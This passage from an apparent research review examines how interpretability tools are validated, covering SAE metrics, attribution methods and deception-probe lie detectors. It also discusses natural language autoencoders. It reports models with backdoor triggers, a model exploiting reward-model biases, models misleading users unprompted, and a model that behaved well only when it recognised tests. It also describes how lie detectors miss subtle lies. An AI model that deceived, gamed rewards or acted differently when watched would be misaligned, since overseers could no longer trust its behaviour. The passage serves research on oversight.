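SCR with 500 latents gives similar results on every run but tends to rank better SAEs lower, so averaging more runs would only make a user more confident in the wrong choice. TPP at its standard setting has no correlation with the quality of an SAE's directions and a strong negative correlation with the quality of its latents' firing.

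Sparse probing did best. Its correlation with the true directions reached +0.87 when the probe could use 16 latents and the target combined two or three learned features (for example, "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both firing"). For single features, the same 16-latent probe was over 99% accurate on almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score can barely distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one. Its correlation with true firing was also weaker, and negative in this case (−0.22). Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either the true directions or true firing, which is a lenient standard.

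### Negative controls and a perfect dictionary

The rarest features serve as a negative control, a case in which a sound metric should show no effect. The 4,096-latent SAEs should have no latents for these features, so a metric's scores on them should not depend on how good the SAE is. Sparse probing roughly met this condition on single features, with correlations between +0.01 and +0.23, but TPP did not. TPP's correlation with the true directions was higher for features outside the dictionary (+0.42 at the standard setting) than for those inside it (−0.03), so it must be responding to something other than how well the SAE learned its own features.

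Chanin also damaged SAEs on purpose. Shuffling a Gemma SAE's dictionary directions doesn't change when its latents fire, but it pairs them with the wrong directions. The sparse probing score hardly changed (0.858 before, 0.857 after), and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002. SCR therefore passed a control that sparse probing failed, even though sparse probing tracks true quality better among SAEs that people might train.

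The opposite check uses a perfect SAE. Chanin built an *oracle* whose dictionary consists of the true directions of the first 4,096 features and whose latents take the true values. At SCR's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat the oracle, though none should have. This may be because the unwanted property in these tests consists of only one or two features. The oracle represents them with one or two latents, so at least eight of the ten latents that SCR removes must represent something else. An SAE that spreads the property over ten latents might lose less unrelated information when they are removed.

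### How far synthetic results carry over

Results on one synthetic model may not hold for a slightly different one. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of SynthSAEBench that changed how often features fire or how much their strengths vary.

| Synthetic model | SCR, standard setting | Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Strengths vary more | +0.90 | +0.90 |
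| Features fire half as often | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | −0.10 | +1.00 |

Chanin argues that SCR's swing from +0.90 to −0.10 is too large to come from noise in the choice of tasks. But each variant has only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. For two unrelated rankings of five items, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5-1}}=0.5,$$

so the choice of SAEs could account for much of the swing. Sparse probing moved just as far, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes its zero to an irregular relation between sparsity and true quality in that variant. The negative control also weakened: in two of the variants, sparse probing's correlation on features outside the dictionary rose to about +0.7, because those features fired often enough for a probe to detect them through related latents.

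Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, and says that passing the audit does not prove a metric valid on language models, where unmeasured biases may remain. The evidence against these two metrics is stronger than the evidence for the others. A metric that scores flawed SAEs above a perfect one is unsound as a general measure of quality, whereas sparse probing's +0.87 may depend on features that combine by simple addition and have random directions. Synthetic data cannot test automated descriptions, because its features have no meaning to describe.

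### Language models with a trained-in behaviour

Researchers have also trained language models to behave in a known way, which makes them a middle ground between these artificial cases and ordinary language models. Examples include the sleeper agents with hidden triggers, Braun's models trained on known test questions, and Cooney and colleagues' models with checked beliefs. Here the instrument has to find one known thing among everything else that a real model computes.

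Lee and colleagues made a simple model of this kind by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B to give a fixed one-token response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. An attribution method should then assign all the credit for the response to that word. The researchers also trained a second version to respond to the trigger more reliably, but this damaged its other abilities more.

| Method | Credit to the trigger, first version | Credit to the trigger, more reliable version |
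|---|---|---|
| Removing each word in turn | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Removing each word in turn gets a perfect score almost by definition, since the trigger is the word whose removal stops the response. The failure of integrated gradients is more informative. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method is ill-suited to text because it averages over points between words, which don't correspond to any real input. The low scores in the first column are harder to interpret, because the methods may have missed the trigger or the model may not have relied on it consistently. To be surer that the model relied on the trigger, Lee and colleagues had to use one that was worse at everything else.

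When researchers train a behaviour into a model, they know which inputs should trigger it and can confirm this by removing the trigger. They do not know which activations produce the behaviour, so they cannot use the model to check a circuit or an SAE's dictionary, as they can with a constrained network or artificial activations. The behaviour may also be unusually easy to find, as the triggers in the sleeper agents seem to have been. A tendency that a model picked up gradually in ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace, and a probe that catches every sleeper agent could still miss it.

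## Confident errors when a tested instrument is put to use

Suppose a lie detector has passed its tests, including tests on models with known answers, and a company starts running it on every reply its model writes. The detector can still mislead the company for three reasons, each of which calls for a different check.

| Cause | What goes wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lies are rare | The error rates are the same as in the tests, but honest replies vastly outnumber lies | Estimate how common lies are and calculate |
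| The replies differ from the test set | The error rates change | Label a sample of replies from actual use |
| The score followed a confound | The detector responds to something that accompanied lying in the tests | Find or build cases where the two come apart |

The causes can combine. A confound may do no harm until the replies change and it stops accompanying lies.

### When lies are rare

A lie detector might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest replies. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 99% of its flags would be correct. In use, perhaps only 1 reply in 10,000 is a lie. Out of a million replies, the detector would then flag 95 of the 100 lies and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest replies, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags would be correct.

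In general, if a share $\pi$ of replies are lies, and the detector flags a share $t$ of lies and $f$ of honest replies, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest reply in 10,500. Even if a team sees no false alarms, it has to check about 32,000 honest replies to be 95% confident that the rate is this low.

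The AUROC does not reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common lies are. If the scores for lies and for honest replies are normally distributed with the same spread, the imaginary detector has an AUROC of 0.998. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares probes on different types of lie, uses the AUROC as its main measure but acknowledges that deployed detectors need strict limits on false alarms.

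The detector may still be worth running, because a reviewer who reads only the flagged replies finds 95 of the 100 lies while reading about 1% of the total. But a company that treated every flag as proof of a lie would be wrong about more than 99% of the flagged replies.

### When the replies differ from the test set

A detector flags a reply when its score passes a threshold. Suppose the scores of honest replies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of them. If every reply in actual use scores 0.5 higher, perhaps because the replies are longer, the detector flags 3.4% of honest replies. The AUROC stays the same because the lies also score 0.5 higher.

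Small differences in how developers set the threshold also matter. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce a published deception probe's performance only by following its code where it appeared to differ from the paper. The paper described averaging the scores within each reply and choosing a threshold that 1% of replies would pass, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, which vary more than averages. According to Cooney and colleagues, the probe's developers had noted that thresholds are unstable in practice, since a small change such as using a different layer can greatly alter the share of lies a probe catches.

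A new kind of deception can also change how well a probe ranks replies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a probe from prompts telling Gemma-2-9B to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to lie about facts it can state correctly. They then trained probes on prompts describing specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Picking the best of these probes for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797.

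Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations choose a probe for the kind of deception that worries them. The figure of 0.797 is an upper limit for this approach, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its results on the same dataset. An organisation would have to choose a probe in advance, and may not know what kind of deception to expect.

Broader training data may help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on transcripts from 28 sources and compared it with Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe on models that lie about a hidden goal. The median AUROC was 0.94 for their probe and 0.75 for Cooney's. The probes also use different layers and tokens, so the training data may explain only part of the gap.

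### Lies that nobody asked for

A detector's failure on the cases that matter can go unnoticed even when the test set includes them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a detector on scenarios in which a model knows a damaging fact and a user asks a relevant question. Most of the deceptive replies came after an added instruction told the model to deceive, but in the rest the model misled the user without one.

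| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on all replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Unprompted lies among the deceptive replies | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |
| Unprompted lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

When all the lies are compared with the same honest replies, the overall AUROC is a weighted average. If a share $w$ of the lies are unprompted, then

$$A=(1-w)\,A_{\text{prompted}}+w\,A_{\text{unprompted}}.$$

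For the larger model, $w$ is about 0.042. A detector that ranked every prompted lie correctly and scored the unprompted ones at random would have an AUROC of $0.958+0.042\times0.5$, or about 0.98. The reported 0.98 is therefore no evidence that the detector can detect unprompted lies.

The researchers also compared each lie with a truthful reply to the same scenario, so that differences between scenarios could not affect the result. The detectors scored the lie higher than the truthful reply 90% to 100% of the time when the lie was prompted, but only 53% to 72% of the time when it was unprompted.

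The researchers do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. Many mislead by omission or euphemism, and some reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply. In one scenario, a religious leader asks how safely a company has transported his donations. An audit has found that explosives disguised as religious artefacts passed its checkpoint. The truthful reply and the supposedly deceptive one disclose this in nearly the same words, and the detector scores both 0.09.

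That is a good reason to doubt some of the labels. But the unprompted lies were subtler than the prompted ones and also lacked an instruction, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference made them hard to detect. Testing blatant unprompted lies and subtle prompted ones would help. In the meantime, a company worried about its model misleading users by omission should not rely on this detector. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that developers present some probes as deception detectors but effectively train them to detect lies.

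### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People use attribution maps to find confounds that a classifier relies on, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works when the user does not suspect the confound. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs after adding a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. To check whether a model relied on the mark, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

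On dog photos with a tag, the faulty models' maps highlighted the tag. Their average similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is identical. But the normal models' maps scored 0.73 to 0.81, although those models did not rely on the tag, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a shortcut. Maps could highlight the tag only in images that contained it, and all the methods struggled with the blurred background.

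The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table shows median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
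| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Attribution maps made people somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty model, but their rating of 3 was not a rejection. Only people who had the warning and saw concept scores rejected it. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so it can reveal a shortcut only if someone thinks to test for it.

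Later evidence is mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), attribution maps helped people detect a bias and identify new strategies, but did not help them understand a model's failures, though the maps seemed equally faithful in all three cases. One proposed reason is that a map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matters.

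Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The AUROC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had learned to use it as a shortcut.

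Five attribution methods gave watermarked pixels about twice the average importance, regardless of how the researchers trained the network. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

These maps may still be correct, because a watermark can change the output of a network that has never seen one. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half of the test photos had them. But the result makes a highlighted watermark weaker evidence that a network has learned to use watermarks as a shortcut. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used an attribution map to show that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Given Clark and colleagues' evidence,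 the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not learned to use it.

Some researchers instead look for patterns across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work that clustered attribution maps and found shortcuts without anyone having to suspect them first. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to regions of training images, and report that this exposes shortcuts that ordinary attribution misses. Once researchers suspect a shortcut, they can test it more directly by adding the mark to other images and counting how many predictions change.

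### Checking one instrument against another

When nobody knows the right answer, a second instrument can provide some evidence. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed judging such evidence by whether measures of the same target agree across different methods, and whether they agree more than measures of different targets do.

Suppose a researcher measures lying and role-play in two ways each, with a probe and with a follow-up question to the model. Let each score be $0.5$ times its target plus $0.7$ times a bias shared by all scores from the same method, plus noise, with a total variance of 1. The targets and biases are independent, each with variance 1. The two lying scores then correlate at $0.5^2=0.25$, while the lying probe and the role-play probe correlate at $0.7^2=0.49$, so the probe scores depend more on the method than on the behavior they are meant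 to measure.

Researchers can test deception probes by scoring the same transcripts with several of them and with probes for things that often accompany deception, such as role-play or false content. If the deception probes measure deception, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with those of the other probes.

But two probes can correlate strongly without sharing errors. If each separates equal numbers of lies and honest replies with an AUROC of 0.98, they correlate at about 0.68 even if their errors are unrelated. The correlation among honest replies alone is more revealing. If the labels are right, lying can't explain any of that agreement, so it points to a shared confound. Gupta and colleagues found such a shared error when two published deception probes both flagged nearly all examples of sarcasm and of a "wrong answers only" game.

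Probes trained on similar data are especially likely to share errors. Let $T$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $C$ be a confound with the same two values, and let the activation be

$$h=T\,\delta_T+C\,\delta_C,$$

where $\delta_T$ and $\delta_C$ are perpendicular directions. If $T$ and $C$ always agree in the training data, the difference of means is $u=2(\delta_T+\delta_C)$. A true statement with $C=-1$ then gets the score

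$$u\cdot h=2\bigl(\|\delta_T\|^2-\|\delta_C\|^2\bigr),$$

which is negative whenever the confound has the longer direction. A second dataset on other topics gives the same $u$ if $T$ and $C$ always agree there too. Both probes will then call this true statement false, and their agreement will make the mistake look more credible.

The detectors for unprompted lies may be an example. One version was trained on the model's own replies and another on replies written by others, but both used the same collection of scenarios, and both missed most unprompted lies.

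Shared errors also limit how much a second detector can help with rare lies. Suppose the company in the first example adds another detector with the same error rates and acts only when both flag a reply. The share of flags that are correct rises from 0.9% to 47% if the detectors' errors are independent, but stays at 0.9% if they make the same errors.

### Natural language autoencoders

Cross-checking is particularly important for an instrument that Anthropic introduced in May 2026, because its output is plain text that is easy to read and believe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that they train together. The first receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$. The second receives only the explanation and produces a reconstruction $R(z)$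 of the activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h-R(z)\|_2^2.$$

The finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduces accuracy only slightly, so the two models probably don't rely on a hidden code.

The training objective does not require the explanations to be true. Before the joint training, the first model learns to imitate summaries in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, describes what another model must be "thinking about" as it reads a text, so the explanations might sound like thoughts even if they were inaccurate.

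Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs make many false claims about the text being processed, at a rate that stays roughly the same throughout training. One explanation for a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

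All of these checks concern claims about the input, which a reader can look up. The error rate for claims about the model's reasoning may be different. The researchers therefore corroborated several findings by other means:

- **Training data:** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.
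- **A second instrument:** A rigged tool gave the model 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the effects of SAE latents, some of which stood for numbers ending in 91.
- **Intervention:** The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, along with related words, and converted both versions back to activations. When they added the difference to the model's activation, it changed the rhyme it was writing about half of the time.

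The training data are the strongest evidence because they are independent of the NLA. The intervention is less independent, since it relies on the NLA's own reconstruction model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that the model does not express. They took explanations at 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any explanation included a claim that the model was being tested. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 4% for real coding sessions. The measure rose when the researchers added a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations, fell when they subtracted it, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

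These are sensible predictions to test, but a score that only tracked test-like content could also satisfy them, because evaluations contain more of it than coding sessions and realistic prompts contain less. The 4% came from two sessions, both about designing evaluations, so the topic alone may trigger the measure. Applying Campbell and Fiske's method would require a larger set of ordinary conversations about testing, to check whether the measure can distinguish the topic from the belief.

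The researchers claim only that the measure moves in the expected direction, so a result of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected less awareness than the model had put into words.

### Usefulness as a standard

A researcher can judge an instrument by what people can do with it instead of by whether it measures what it is named after. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed judging methods by "proxy tasks", which have checkable outcomes and stand in for a larger goal. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The post also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

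The team argues mainly from its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how sparse and accurate their reconstructions were, without knowing how accurate they had to be. It learned far more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false, so the team gave SAEs a lower priority, although it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

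NLAs have had some success by this standard. In one test, AI agents investigated a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that had scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But when agents could search just the pretraining documents, which described the biases, search alone worked well and adding the NLA gave no further benefit.

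Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind points out that a lie detector could excel on a benchmark by responding only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways the task and the real goal could diverge.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues for a stricter standard, under which claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a gender for the doctor. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could be responding either to doctors or to men. Both interpretations can be falsifiable, and both hold up in every repeat of the analysis on similar data.

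If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, and an engineer might want to suppress the neuron. If it responds to men, suppressing it could spoil correct translations. Sentences that mention a female doctor would distinguish the two interpretations, so the engineer should test those before changing anything. Good performance on the original data would not help the engineer decide.

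The two positions overlap because Google DeepMind counts a successful prediction about a model as a proxy task. They differ mainly over uses where a score predicts well but nobody has established what it measures.

### When the name has to be right

A score only needs to predict its target when the cases resemble those in the test and somebody can check the outcomes. A company can use a score to block inputs that trigger a known backdoor, or to choose which transcripts a person should read first, even if the score tracks a confound. The company has to keep checking samples in case the confound stops correlating with the target.

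The name has to be right when people rely on it beyond the cases they can check:

- An auditor certifies that a model does not believe it has a hidden goal.
- A researcher reports that larger models are more aware of being evaluated.
- An engineer removes a direction in order to remove gender bias.
- A bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have changed its decision.

A practical success can also depend on whether a direction is labelled correctly. Google DeepMind's leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests but had become much better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. That figure measures behaviour after the subtraction, and it estimates how the model would behave if it did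 not suspect a test only if the direction carries evaluation awareness and little else. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty of such work is verifying that the behaviour is not just a side effect of the intervention.
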